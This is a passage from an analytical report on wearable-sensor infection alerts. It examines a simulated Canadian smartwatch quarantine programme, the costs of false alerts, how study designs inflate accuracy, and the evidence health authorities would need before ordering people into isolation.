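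## A simulated wearable quarantine programme in Canada and the cost of each error

No country appears to have confined people at home because of smartwatch alerts, so estimates of what such a programme would achieve come from simulations. Duarte, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying wearable sensors for pandemic mitigation*, simulated one for Canada's second COVID-19 wave, from 1 September 2020 to 20 February 2021. They based the alerts on Stanford's NightSignal algorithm. Michael Snyder, who led the Stanford team, was a co-author.

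### How an alert leads to quarantine in the model

The model divides the population into compartments and calculates how many people move between them each day. A susceptible person who catches the virus becomes "exposed", meaning infected but not yet infectious, and then infectious without symptoms. Later, 60% develop symptoms and 40% never do. Both groups eventually move to a "removed" compartment, where they no longer spread the virus. Duarte (2022), in a master's thesis of the same title, gives the average durations: three days exposed, two days infectious before symptoms could start, and two more days infectious after that.

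Smartwatch wearers have their own compartments. If an infected wearer without symptoms gets an alert and complies, they go into "correct" quarantine for two days while they wait for a laboratory result, then isolate until they recover. A susceptible wearer who complies with a false alert goes into "incorrect" quarantine and returns to the susceptible compartment two days later. Wearers who do not comply carry on as before. Alerts have no effect on people with symptoms, because many of them were already staying at home.

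| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 4% of Canadians | Device ownership of 22–25%, reduced for people who would not install the app or wear the watch enough |
| Adherence | 50% of alerts | Figures from several countries, from 14% to 86% |
| Sensitivity | 80% per infection | Stanford study |
| Specificity | 92% per day | 0.0819 false alerts per healthy wearer per day in the Stanford data |
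| Laboratory test | Result in 2 days, never wrong | Canadian waits of 1–3 days; accuracy assumed |

The model spreads the 80% sensitivity over the seven days from exposure to the end of infectiousness, so an infected wearer without symptoms has about an 11% chance of an alert each day, compared with 8% for an uninfected wearer. The daily likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.4.

The 8% is also uncertain, because the Stanford article's own figures conflict and imply false-alert rates from about 5% to 12% a day.

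### The published results and the earlier version

In the published article, the programme averted 366,143 infections, or 15.6% of the wave. On any given day, between 75,000 and 125,000 uninfected wearers were in quarantine. The programme also needed 40,000 to 65,000 extra laboratory tests a day, which raised demand by about half.

The average wearer spent just over two days a month in quarantine while uninfected. That average includes alerts people ignored, so a wearer who complied with every alert would lose about four days a month. Over the whole wave, wearers spent roughly 18 million days in unnecessary quarantine, or about 50 days for each infection averted.

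The published article and the thesis both report a 16% reduction in infections and attribute 22% of that reduction to quarantining uninfected wearers. In an earlier preprint, these figures were 9% and 29%. The preprint assumed the same uptake, adherence and watch error rates, but people stayed infectious for seven days instead of four. The change in infectious period probably explains most of the difference, because when the period is shorter, more of the transmission happens before symptoms, when the alerts can prevent it.

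### Why confining uninfected people counts as a benefit

New infections in such a model depend on how many infectious people there are and how many susceptible people they can meet. Quarantining an uninfected person temporarily reduces the number of susceptible people they can meet. With perfect specificity, the programme would quarantine nobody by mistake and would avert 12.1% of infections instead of 15.6%. By the same logic, slower laboratory testing would avert more infections, because it would keep uninfected people at home for longer.

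False alerts kept only about 0.3% of Canadians at home at any one time, but small reductions in transmission compound. If transmission is 0.3% lower in each generation of infections, and a generation takes a week, daily infections are about 7% lower after 25 weeks.

Keeping uninfected people at home does prevent infections, and lockdowns rely on this effect, but smartwatch alerts are a poor way to achieve it. In the simulation, false alerts averted about 83,000 infections but kept people at home for 18 million days, which is more than 200 days per infection averted. Confining people at random for the same number of days would give the same benefit without the watches.

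### What the model leaves out

Compounding also makes the results sensitive to an assumption about behaviour. Duarte and colleagues inferred how easily the virus had spread on each day of the real wave and kept those rates in the simulation. In practice, governments and individuals relax precautions when cases fall, which would reduce the benefit.

The simulated benefit is large relative to the number of people detected. In a version of the programme that added rapid tests, the figures imply that about 20,000 infected people were quarantined over the wave and 263,000 infections were averted, or about 13 for each infected person quarantined. The estimates for the second NHS app work out at roughly three to six infections averted per infected contact, although they cover a shorter period.

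Estimates for Canada's actual contact-tracing app were far lower. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that the app averted 6,284 to 10,894 cases in six provinces between March and July 2021. This range is not directly comparable with the simulated figure of 366,143, because the app worked differently, ran during a later wave and depended on users reporting positive tests. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about the simulated figure.

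Duarte and colleagues list other simplifications, including treating wearers as typical Canadians, although age, income and education affect who owns a watch. They also kept adherence constant, but warned that so many false alerts would probably undermine public confidence. Raising adherence from 20% to 80% tripled the reduction in infections, from 7.2% to 22.1%, so the programme would prevent fewer infections if a loss of trust lowered adherence.

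Some epidemic models do not count unnecessary isolation. *A model with exposure in the epidemiological sense. Part 1* (2026) points out that contact-tracing simulations often follow only infected contacts. Its own model also includes exposed people who never develop the disease. The days these people spend in isolation rise steeply when the probability of infection after exposure is just high enough for an epidemic to grow.

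### Better specificity or a rapid test

Duarte and colleagues tried two ways to reduce unnecessary quarantine. Raising the daily specificity from 92% to 98.4% cut it from about 2.15 to 0.45 days per wearer per month. Asking wearers to take a rapid antigen test after each alert, and to quarantine only if it was positive, worked far better.

| Programme | Infections averted | Unnecessary quarantine per wearer per month | Rapid tests per day | Extra laboratory tests per day |
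|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine after every alert | 366,000 (15.6%) | 2.15 days | None | 40,000–65,000 |
| Rapid test first | 263,000 (11.2%) | 0.007 days | 55,600 | 284 |
| Rapid test first, with better alerts | 303,000 (12.9%) | 0.001 days | 11,200 | 167 |

The better alerts in the last row have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 98.4%. Adding the rapid test to ordinary alerts cut unnecessary quarantine about 300-fold, to around ten minutes a month. It also averted fewer infections, mostly because uninfected people were no longer quarantined. Cases missed by the rapid test account for only about one percentage point of this drop.

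The same row implies that only about one alert in 400 in this model went to an infected person, a PPV of roughly 0.2%. Of 55,600 rapid tests a day, 284 were positive, but the assumed specificity of 99.7% would produce about 167 false positives, leaving about 117 true ones. The alerts add little to the rapid tests, since testing wearers at random would find about 70% as many infections per test.

The rapid test's assumed sensitivity of 91.1% is probably too high, since independent evaluations found lower values in people without symptoms. The model also applies this figure to people in their first three days of infection, when they may carry too little virus for an antigen test to detect. Infection is more likely in people who have received an alert, and this lowers the test's negative predictive value. Duarte argued incorrectly that it raises that value.

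### Using alerts to decide who gets a scarce test

When tests are scarce, a weak alert can still help to distribute them. Quer, Kolbeinsson and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing COVID-19 testing resources use with wearable sensors*, compared testing at random times with testing after an alert. They measured how many days an infected person remained infectious and undetected, which under their assumptions averages five without any testing programme.

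| | Random times | Alert, no symptoms reported | Alert, symptoms reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected infectious days with 2 tests a month | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Tests a month needed to reach 2 undetected days | 12 | 5 | 2.5 |

For the 3.0 days to be right, infected wearers without symptoms would have to get an alert on about 19% of days, compared with 7% for everyone else. That is a likelihood ratio of nearly 3, compared with about half that for the Canadian model and about 1 for COVID-RED's bracelet algorithm. Quer and colleagues took their error rates from an earlier study of stored data, and warn that such studies can exaggerate how well an algorithm will perform in real use.

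They also assumed that people take the test when they get an alert. If only 23% of alerts led to a test, as in the Scripps trial, wearers without symptoms would average about 4.4 undetected days, though they would also use far fewer tests. Using alerts to prompt tests is still easier to defend than using them to quarantine people, because a false alert mainly wastes a test.

### Smartwatch models for the next pandemic

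More recent modelling is more optimistic. In *Terminating pandemics with smartwatches*, Vesinurm, Ndeffo-Mbah and colleagues (2025) estimated how far the reproduction number would fall if people cut their contacts by 66% after an alert. The reproduction number is the average number of people each case infects, and an epidemic shrinks when it is below 1.

| Virus | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
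| Original COVID-19 virus | 2.55 | 1.37 |
| Delta variant | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| Omicron variant | 4.15 | 2.20 |
| Pandemic influenza | 1.55 | 0.81 |
| Seasonal influenza | 1.28 | 0.74 |

For the original virus, this is a 46% reduction. If 4% of people wore a watch, as in the Canadian model, and each reduced their transmission by that much, the reproduction number would fall only from 2.55 to about 2.50.

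The results also depend on how well watches detect infection. Aalto University's *Study*, a press release about the model, cites an accuracy of 88% for COVID-19 and 90% for influenza. Texas A&M University (2025) mentions detection as early as 12 hours after infection. Field results give little support to either claim. Stanford's median warning, three days before symptoms, would usually come several days after infection. Even at its loosest setting, Fitbit's 2020 classifier missed about four in five people the day before they fell ill.

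A reproduction number also does not measure how many uninfected people would cut their contacts. At Northwell's false-alert rate of about 2% a day, and with the Canadian model's 50% adherence and two-day wait, the average wearer would spend about 0.6 days a month in unnecessary quarantine. If half of all uninfected days produced an alert, as Zwiers and colleagues found in one of their analyses, the average would be about ten days a month.

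Newer algorithms may do better, but the evidence so far does not show how they would perform in a quarantine programme. *Early Detection of Infectious Diseases Using Wearable Sensor Data* (López-Vizcaíno, 2026) analysed stored Fitbit data from 435 people and reported warnings about 5.5 days before diagnosis. The best version had an F1 score of 0.784. This score combines sensitivity and PPV, so it would be lower in a population where fewer people were ill. McGill University's *Montreal researchers use AI and wearable sensors to detect inflammation* describes a system that detected inflammation with a sensitivity of nearly 90%, but it was tested on 55 healthy adults given a live influenza vaccine, not on people who caught infections in daily life.

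Märt Vesinurm, the 2025 model's lead author, suggested to Aalto University that people could respond to an alert by taking a test, wearing a mask or putting off a visit to a grandparent. These responses burden people much less than quarantine does, so they need much weaker evidence.

### When isolation does more good than harm

How much evidence isolation needs depends on the harm of each error. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is infected, and C the harm of isolating someone who is not. Let B be the net benefit of isolating someone who is infected: the harm prevented to others, minus the burden on that person. The expected benefit of isolating the flagged person is p × B, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. Isolation does more good than harm if

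p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

If B is ten times C, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Isolation is then worthwhile if it confines fewer than ten uninfected people for each infected one.

Northwell's alerts had a PPV of about 4% for COVID-19 and 9% for any respiratory virus. If C is 1 and B is 10, isolating 100 flagged people at a PPV of 4% would bring a benefit of 40 and a harm of 96. At 9%, the benefit would be 90 and the harm 91, which are almost equal. But the 9% includes common colds, which usually do less harm than COVID-19. For those infections, B would be smaller and the threshold higher, so the larger PPV does not strengthen the case for isolation.

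The threshold also changes with the disease and with the terms of isolation. In the table below, the unit of harm is one day at home for an uninfected person, so a five-day order has a C of 5. Isolating an infected person prevents harm equal to 55 such days. Subtracting the 5 days that person spends at home gives a B of 50. All the values are invented.

| Situation | C | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
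| Five-day order | 5 | 50 | 9.1% |
| Sick pay halves the burden of each day | 2.5 | 52.5 | 4.5% |
| Ten-day order, with little extra transmission prevented | 10 | 50 | 16.7% |
| Each infection does five times as much harm | 5 | 270 | 1.8% |
| Alert comes after half of the transmission | 5 | 22.5 | 18.2% |
| Test result after one day at home | 1.04 | 46 | 2.2% |
| Rapid test first, isolation only if positive | 0.15 | 44.9 | 0.3% |

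The last two rows assume a test that detects 90% of infections and clears 99% of uninfected people, and the last row treats the inconvenience of testing as equal to a tenth of a day. At a PPV of 4%, a five-day order would do more harm than good, but a one-day wait for a test result would be justified. A five-day order would also be justified at that PPV if the disease were much more dangerous.

Sick pay prevents the hardship of a missed rent payment and moves some of the cost from the flagged person to the public, who receive most of the benefit. It does not remove the whole cost, because someone else has to pay for it and the work still goes undone. C is higher for someone paid by the shift than for someone who can work from home, and higher still for those who suffered the kinds of harm documented in Israel.

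PPV can differ widely between groups of people flagged by the same programme. Among the Northwell alerts that led to a test, the average PPV was 12.3%, above the 9.1% threshold. But by the rough estimate given earlier, the PPV was about 52% for alerts with respiratory symptoms and only 4% for those without, and more than four in five of the tested alerts came without symptoms. An order based on the average would confine people in both groups, although the evidence would justify isolating only those with symptoms.

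### Missed cases and false reassurance

The programme loses the benefit B each time it misses a case. To decide whether to loosen the alert threshold and catch more infections, a designer needs the PPV of the additional alerts, which is lower than the average PPV.

Suppose that 500 of 100,000 wearers will develop symptoms tomorrow. Lowering the specificity of Fitbit's 2020 classifier from 95% to 90% would flag 30 more of those 500, along with 4,975 more uninfected people. The additional alerts would have a PPV of 0.6%, compared with about 1% for all alerts at 90% specificity. Isolating the additional people would be worthwhile only if B were more than 166 times C.

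Missed cases do more harm if people treat the absence of an alert as a sign that they are healthy. At a specificity of 95%, the Fitbit classifier flagged 15% of people on the day before their symptoms began. With the same 500 infections, a wearer without an alert would have a 0.45% probability of infection, compared with 0.50% before checking the watch, so the absence of an alert would be almost no reason to think it safe to visit a frail relative.

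The lack of an alert could be more dangerous for someone who already feels ill. In the Virus Watch study, about 15% of people with symptoms on the official British list had COVID-19. The Fitbit classifier flagged 44% of days in the first week of symptoms, so a person with those symptoms and no alert would still have about a 9% chance of being infected. That is twice the probability for a Northwell wearer who gets an alert, yet only the Northwell wearer would be prompted to take a test.

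Duarte and colleagues also considered wearers who take more risks because they have had no alert. A rough calculation from the thesis's equations suggests that the programme's entire benefit would disappear if wearers without symptoms increased their contacts by about a quarter. With a rapid test after each alert, an increase of about a sixth would cancel the benefit, because the programme would no longer gain from keeping uninfected people at home. The researchers concluded that public health leaders would have to make clear that people who have had no alert may still be infected.

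## What the cases show about the evidence needed before isolating people

The seven cases range from a prototype that nobody tested on infected people to a national programme of quarantine orders.

| Case | Input | Who set the threshold | Tested on | Reference test | Action | Chance to correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm-and-neck prototype | Vital signs, coughs, answers to questions | Designers, advised by two specialists | A few people, for coughing only | None | Class shown in an app | Left to health workers |
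| Isle of Wight app | Reported symptoms, Bluetooth contacts | Designers, from the official contact rule | Island residents | None in the app | Warning to contacts | None in the trial version |
| Stanford | Night-time heart rate | Researchers | Volunteers, 84 of them infected | Self-reported test results | Red mark, no advice | Wearer could ignore it |
| Northwell | Breathing rate, heart rate and its variability | Researchers | 470 hospital staff, students and faculty | Laboratory test, mainly after alerts | Request to test | Negative test |
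| COVID-RED | Bracelet readings, symptoms | Researchers | 3,811 adults in the main analysis | Blood tests for all, virus tests for some | Advice to test | Negative test |
| Israel | Phone location | Health Ministry's contact rule, Shin Bet's search method | The public, two days after approval | Later diagnoses | Binding quarantine order | Appeal while confined |
| Canadian simulation | Simulated heart-rate alerts | Researchers, from Stanford data | Simulated population | Assumed perfect | Simulated quarantine | Laboratory result after two days |

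In every case, designers, researchers or officials chose the threshold, not the people who might have to stay at home. The cases differ most in how severe the action was relative to the strength of the evidence. Israel took the most severe action and prepared the least. Zwiers and colleagues evaluated their system the most thoroughly, but it only advised people to take a test.

The cases also differ in how an error could be corrected. At Northwell and in COVID-RED, a negative test could clear someone who got a false alert. In Israel, an appeal could correct a mistaken notice but offered little to an uninfected person who really had been close to a patient.

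No case included a randomised comparison of whether acting on the alerts protected other people.

### How study designs inflate accuracy

Most published accuracy figures for wearables come from stored data, and how researchers divide and select that data can greatly change the results. Nestor, Hunter and colleagues (2021) measured some of these effects in *Dear Watch, Should I Get a COVID-19 Test?* They had Fitbit data and symptom surveys from 32,198 people in the United States who had a flu-like illness between November 2019 and June 2020. Of these, 204 reported a positive COVID-19 test and 2,554 reported an influenza diagnosis.

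Researchers normally train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. If they split the data at random, both parts contain people from the same weeks, so the model can learn when a disease was common. An ill person in late March 2020 was much more likely to have COVID-19 than one in December 2019, whatever their heart rate. When Nestor and colleagues used a random split and included the week of the year as an input, their model reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they trained it only on earlier weeks and tested it on the following week, the average AUC was 0.55. The later tests also used new people, which may explain part of the drop.

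In these forward-looking tests, the watch data alone flagged 52% of COVID-19 days and 49% of other days, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. The estimates varied widely from week to week because there were so few cases, but the ratio is close to the one COVID-RED found four years later with a different device and algorithm.

Nestor and colleagues got better results by using the watch to decide when to send a symptom survey, and the survey to identify COVID-19. The combination had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 79%, and it reduced surveys by 35%. But the watch model triggered a survey on 71% of ill days and 65% of healthy ones. Sending surveys on a random 65% of days would have cut surveys by the same amount and reached almost as many ill people, so nearly all the useful information came from the survey.

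Training on a balanced sample, as COVID-RED's pilot study did with its network, can help a model learn. But if the test data are balanced too, some results, such as the PPV, are meaningless. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 79%, the PPV is 70% when half of the people tested are infected, but 1.2% when 0.5% of them are.

Researchers can also make a method look more accurate than it is by analysing only the weeks around an illness. Nestor and colleagues showed this with a method that searches for unusual heart-rate readings, evidently the one from Stanford's pilot study. As they shortened people's records in steps of 14 days, the share of people with a detection within two weeks before or after symptoms began rose from 63% to 100%, and the share with a detection in the two weeks before symptoms rose from 40% to 61%. These figures rose without any improvement in the method, because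 if a record covers only the month around an illness, any alert falls close to the illness and counts as a success.

The comparison group may not resemble the people who would use the system. A study that compares COVID-19 patients only with healthy people cannot show how often influenza would trigger an alert. Nestor and colleagues describe an earlier classifier that flagged 80% of people with COVID-19 and 34% of people who had symptoms but tested negative. It also gave false alerts on 4.7% of healthy days, or about 17 a year for someone who is never ill.

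Their own data had the opposite gap, since nobody in the study stayed healthy throughout. But they kept people who often left their watch off, whom other researchers had excluded, and counted each day without a prediction as a healthy result. That is the right choice for testing an isolation system, because an infected person who isn't wearing their watch gets no alert.

### What an area under the curve tells a health authority

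People who test positive also stay at home and walk less, so a model with data from the days after the test may detect the isolation instead of the infection. *A caveat to using wearable sensor data for COVID-19 detection* (Cleary, Fang and colleagues, 2022) investigated this problem among medical interns. *Passive detection of COVID-19 with wearable sensors and explainable machine learning algorithms* (Gadaleta, Radin and colleagues, 2021), a larger study from Scripps Research, shows the size of the effect. It enrolled 38,911 US adults, of whom 1,118 reported a positive swab test and 7,032 a negative one.

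The Scripps model compared readings from the five days before a test with the wearer's baseline. A second version added the five days after the test. The AUCs below are published results, and the other columns are calculations that assume the scores of infected and uninfected people follow bell curves of equal width.

| Symptoms and data used | AUC | Sensitivity at 95% specificity | PPV at a base rate of 0.5% | PPV at a base rate of 10% |
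|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms reported, days before and after test | 0.83 | 38% | 3.7% | 46% |
| Symptoms reported, days before test only | 0.78 | 29% | 2.8% | 39% |
| No symptoms reported, days before and after test | 0.74 | 23% | 2.3% | 34% |
| No symptoms reported, days before test only | 0.66 | 14% | 1.4% | 24% |

The last row corresponds to an early-warning system for people who feel well. With an AUC of 0.66, the model would score an infected person above an uninfected one about two times in three. An authority with few tests could use these scores to decide whom to test first, since testing the people with the highest scores would find more infections than testing at random.

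An authority cannot work out from the AUC alone how many people a programme would confine. That number depends on the threshold the authority chooses and on the base rate, whereas the AUC summarises every possible threshold and does not depend on the base rate. In the last row, the same AUC corresponds to a PPV of 1.4% at a base rate of 0.5%, or 24% at a base rate of 10%. The lower base rate is more realistic for people without symptoms, while the higher one was the infected share among ill people in the Virus Watch study.

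The Scripps AUCs are also based on one score per test. In ordinary use there is no test date to count back from, so the model would have to produce a score every day, and false alerts would accumulate. Gadaleta and colleagues split their data at random instead of by date. Everyone in the analysis had taken a test, so the uninfected group may have included many people with another illness. The app had no way to report an absence of symptoms, so some people in the bottom two rows may have had symptoms they didn't enter.

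Resting heart rate differed only slightly between infected and uninfected people. In the days before the test, the median was 0.23 standard deviations above personal baseline for infected people and 0.04 above for uninfected people. A quarter of the infected people were at least 0.26 standard deviations below their baseline. Among people with symptoms, heart-rate measures accounted for only 6% of the model's reliance on its inputs before the test, and reported symptoms for 60%.

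### What reviews of the field add

By July 2021, researchers had published 12 studies on using wearables to detect COVID-19. Their AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.92, and they detected 20% to 88% of infections before symptoms began. The CEDiD study notes that most of this work was retrospective and relied on self-reported test results. Another 12 studies, including two randomised trials, had published a plan but no results.

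Later reviews pooled more studies but inherited many of their faults. The 2024 meta-analysis *Real-World Accuracy of Wearable Activity Trackers for Detecting Medical Conditions* compares its pooled results with British government benchmarks for COVID-19 screening at work, which require a sensitivity of at least 68% and a specificity of at least 97%. Wearables met the sensitivity benchmark, at 79.5%, but their specificity was only 76.8%. Among 10,000 uninfected employees, the benchmark allows 300 false alerts per round of screening, and the pooled specificity would produce about 2,320. The review calls this specificity "slightly lower" than that of rapid tests, which ranged from 92.4% to 100%, but even the least specific of those tests would produce about 760 false alerts, a third as many as the wearables.

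A preprint review of 20 studies, *Machine Learning in Commercial Wearable Devices for the Quantification of the Performance* (2026), reports a pooled AUC of 0.86. That figure is probably too high because the reviewers used only the highest AUC from each study that tested several algorithms or time windows. Under that rule, the Scripps study would contribute its AUC of 0.83, not 0.66. The reviewers also rated only 40% of the studies as having a low risk of bias in their analysis.

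The searches for both reviews ended before the Northwell and COVID-RED results appeared, so the pooled figures leave out the two most informative field tests of false alerts in daily use.

### The evidence in order

An authority that wants to isolate people because of an automated alert needs six kinds of evidence. Gathering them in this order makes sense because the early steps cost less and can rule out a system before anyone pays for the later ones.

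1. Sensor accuracy across skin tones, ages and health conditions shows whether the readings are right.
2. A test on new people in a later period shows whether the algorithm works outside the data used to build it.
3. A silent trial, in which the system runs without showing anyone its alerts, shows how many infected and uninfected people it flags, and how early.
4. The PPV at the expected base rate shows how many uninfected people an order would confine for each infected one.
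5. A randomised trial of the whole policy shows whether it reduces transmission, and at what cost.
6. Monitoring, with a rule for stopping, shows whether the earlier findings still hold.

Optical sensors are less accurate on some skin tones, as Gadaleta and colleagues acknowledge. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2026), in *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, examined 42 reviews covering more than 150 series of devices. ADA News' *Could wearables help track patient health in post-acute infection syndromes?* reports that performance varied with the measurement, the patients and the setting. If a system compares each new reading with the person's own baseline, a constant error matters little because it shifts both equally. Random error is worse because it can hide a small rise or create a false one.

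Accurate sensors can still lead to unequal treatment. When Nestor and colleagues applied one threshold to everyone, the sensitivity of their combined watch and survey model was 12% lower for Black participants than overall, and its specificity was 10% higher. They concluded that the model would not worsen inequalities. But they also cited evidence that Black people were more likely to catch COVID-19, so the extra missed cases would fall on a group already at higher risk. These differences are uncertain because the study included only 204 infected people.

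A fair test fixes the algorithm and its threshold, then tries them on people and later weeks that weren't used to choose them. The threshold may need regular updates. As COVID-19 declined, Nestor and colleagues got reasonable results only when they chose the threshold using the most recent weeks before each test period.

The main requirement of a silent trial is to test people whether or not the system flags them. Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested people mostly after alerts, and COVID-RED's blood samples could not show when people were infected. CEDiD came closest to meeting the requirement by asking 30 health workers to take a laboratory swab every day for 30 days, but nine tested positive, which was too few to develop an algorithm.

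A trial large enough to measure sensitivity is feasible. Researchers need roughly 62 infections to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. At Northwell's rate of about 350 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people per week, they could expect that many in eight weeks among 2,200 people. Swabbing each person twice a week would take about 35,000 tests in total. Duarte and colleagues estimated that quarantine after every smartwatch alert in Canada would require at least 40,000 extra laboratory tests every day.

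**PPV.** The likelihood ratio from the silent trial and the base rate from current infection surveys together give the PPV. The likelihood ratio also determines the lowest base rate at which an order is worthwhile. In the earlier example, isolation does more good than harm when the PPV is above 9.1%, or odds of 1 to 10. Dividing those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the minimum odds of infection before an alert. For a ratio of 16, the minimum is 1 to 160, a base rate of about 0.6%. For the ratio of about 2.4 that Nestor and colleagues achieved with watch and survey combined, it is 1 to 24, a base rate of 4%.

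Researchers should test the policy itself in a randomised trial, because good detection does not guarantee that the policy works. People may ignore the orders, or the alerts may come too late. Isolation mainly benefits other people, so the trial should randomise whole households, workplaces or districts. If it randomised individuals, keeping one employee at home would also protect colleagues in the comparison group, and the policy would look less effective than it was.

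One group in the trial should take tests at random times without alerts, so that researchers don't mistake the benefit of testing for a benefit of the watch. They should count infections among contacts, days uninfected people spend isolated at home, lost income and distress. They should also check whether people stop reporting symptoms or wearing the device to avoid a quarantine order.

Base rates, viruses and software all change, so the authority has to keep testing random samples of flagged and unflagged people. It should decide in advance what would end the programme, for example a base rate below the calculated minimum, or appeals that take longer than a day. Israel's 21-day limit on each declaration forced regular reviews, but a review is much more useful when the results can be compared with a figure agreed beforehand.

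### What reporting standards cover

Medical researchers have agreed on checklists for describing studies of AI systems that would expose many of the faults above. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests, based on consultation with more than 240 people. It appeared after all seven cases. Researchers who follow it have to state whether they chose the threshold in advance, how they handled missing data, what other illnesses the uninfected participants had, and whether the data match the population that would use the test.

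According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, the TRIPOD+AI standard covers how researchers report the development and internal validation of a prediction model, and the PROBAST+AI standard helps readers judge the model's risk of bias. The DECIDE-AI guideline covers the first small-scale use of a system in patient care. It applies to systems that support a human decision, so an isolation order sent without human review falls outside its main focus.

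Collins (2025), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*, argues that a research article should contain enough information for readers to reach their own conclusions. A checklist can help researchers report that information, but it cannot fix a weak study. One research team left the entries for sample size, fairness and adverse events blank in its copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. For an isolation system, adverse events would include the days that uninfected people spent confined. These standards cover a system's accuracy and early use, and none of them replaces a trial of the whole policy.

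### When an epidemic will not wait

An obvious objection to the six steps is that they take too long. In the two weeks before Israel turned to the Shin Bet, confirmed cases doubled about every three days. Israel could not have completed even an eight-week silent trial before deciding how to respond. Epidemics also disrupt research. The CEDiD study recruited half of its planned 60 participants and ended early because national policy changed at the height of the pandemic. COVID-RED's results appeared in June 2025, too late to influence any decision about lockdowns.

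Imperfect detection can also be valuable if it is fast. Nestor and colleagues cite a simulation of a university campus with 4,990 people over an 80-day semester, in which 4,970 caught the virus when screening was based on symptoms, compared with 162 when it used a daily test with a sensitivity of only 70% and a specificity of 98%. An authority that waited for a better test would have lost control of the outbreak. But that test has a likelihood ratio of 35, far above anything measured for a wearable in daily use, so the example supports frequent virus tests more than smartwatch alerts.

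Researchers can do much of this work before an epidemic. They can test sensor accuracy in advance because it does not depend on the virus, and hospitals could run silent trials every winter with influenza and other common infections. Ethics approval, contracts and a randomisation plan could also be ready beforehand. Researchers cannot measure sensitivity to a new virus until it appears, but they can measure the false-alert rate earlier because it depends on uninfected people.

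The false-alert rate alone can rule out some systems. Even if an algorithm detected every infection, a daily false-alert rate of 2% would limit its likelihood ratio to 50. At a base rate of 0.5%, its PPV would then be at most 20%. With the 12.3% false-alert rate that the Stanford team measured, the PPV would be at most 4%. An authority could calculate these limits years before it needed them.

Introducing a programme in stages can produce evidence without delaying the response. New programmes rarely start everywhere on the same day, so officials could choose at random which districts go first and compare them with those still waiting. Britain began in one place, the Isle of Wight, but without a randomised comparison. If the later app had reached districts in random order, researchers could largely have ruled out that its apparent effect arose because more careful people were more likely to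 use it.

While the evidence is weak, an authority can also begin with weaker actions, such as offering a test after an alert or asking people to stay at home until the result arrives, and reserve longer isolation for those who test positive. However, the Canadian programme averted fewer infections when quarantine required a positive rapid test. For a much deadlier disease, an authority might reasonably accept more false alerts, but not alerts that are no better than chance at identifying infected people.

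The argument from urgency is strongest in the first weeks and weakens as data accumulate. When Israel resumed phone tracking in July 2020, it had nearly three months of results from the first round. If the Health Ministry had tested a random sample of the contacts identified by the Shin Bet in the spring, it would have known much more about the people it was about to confine.
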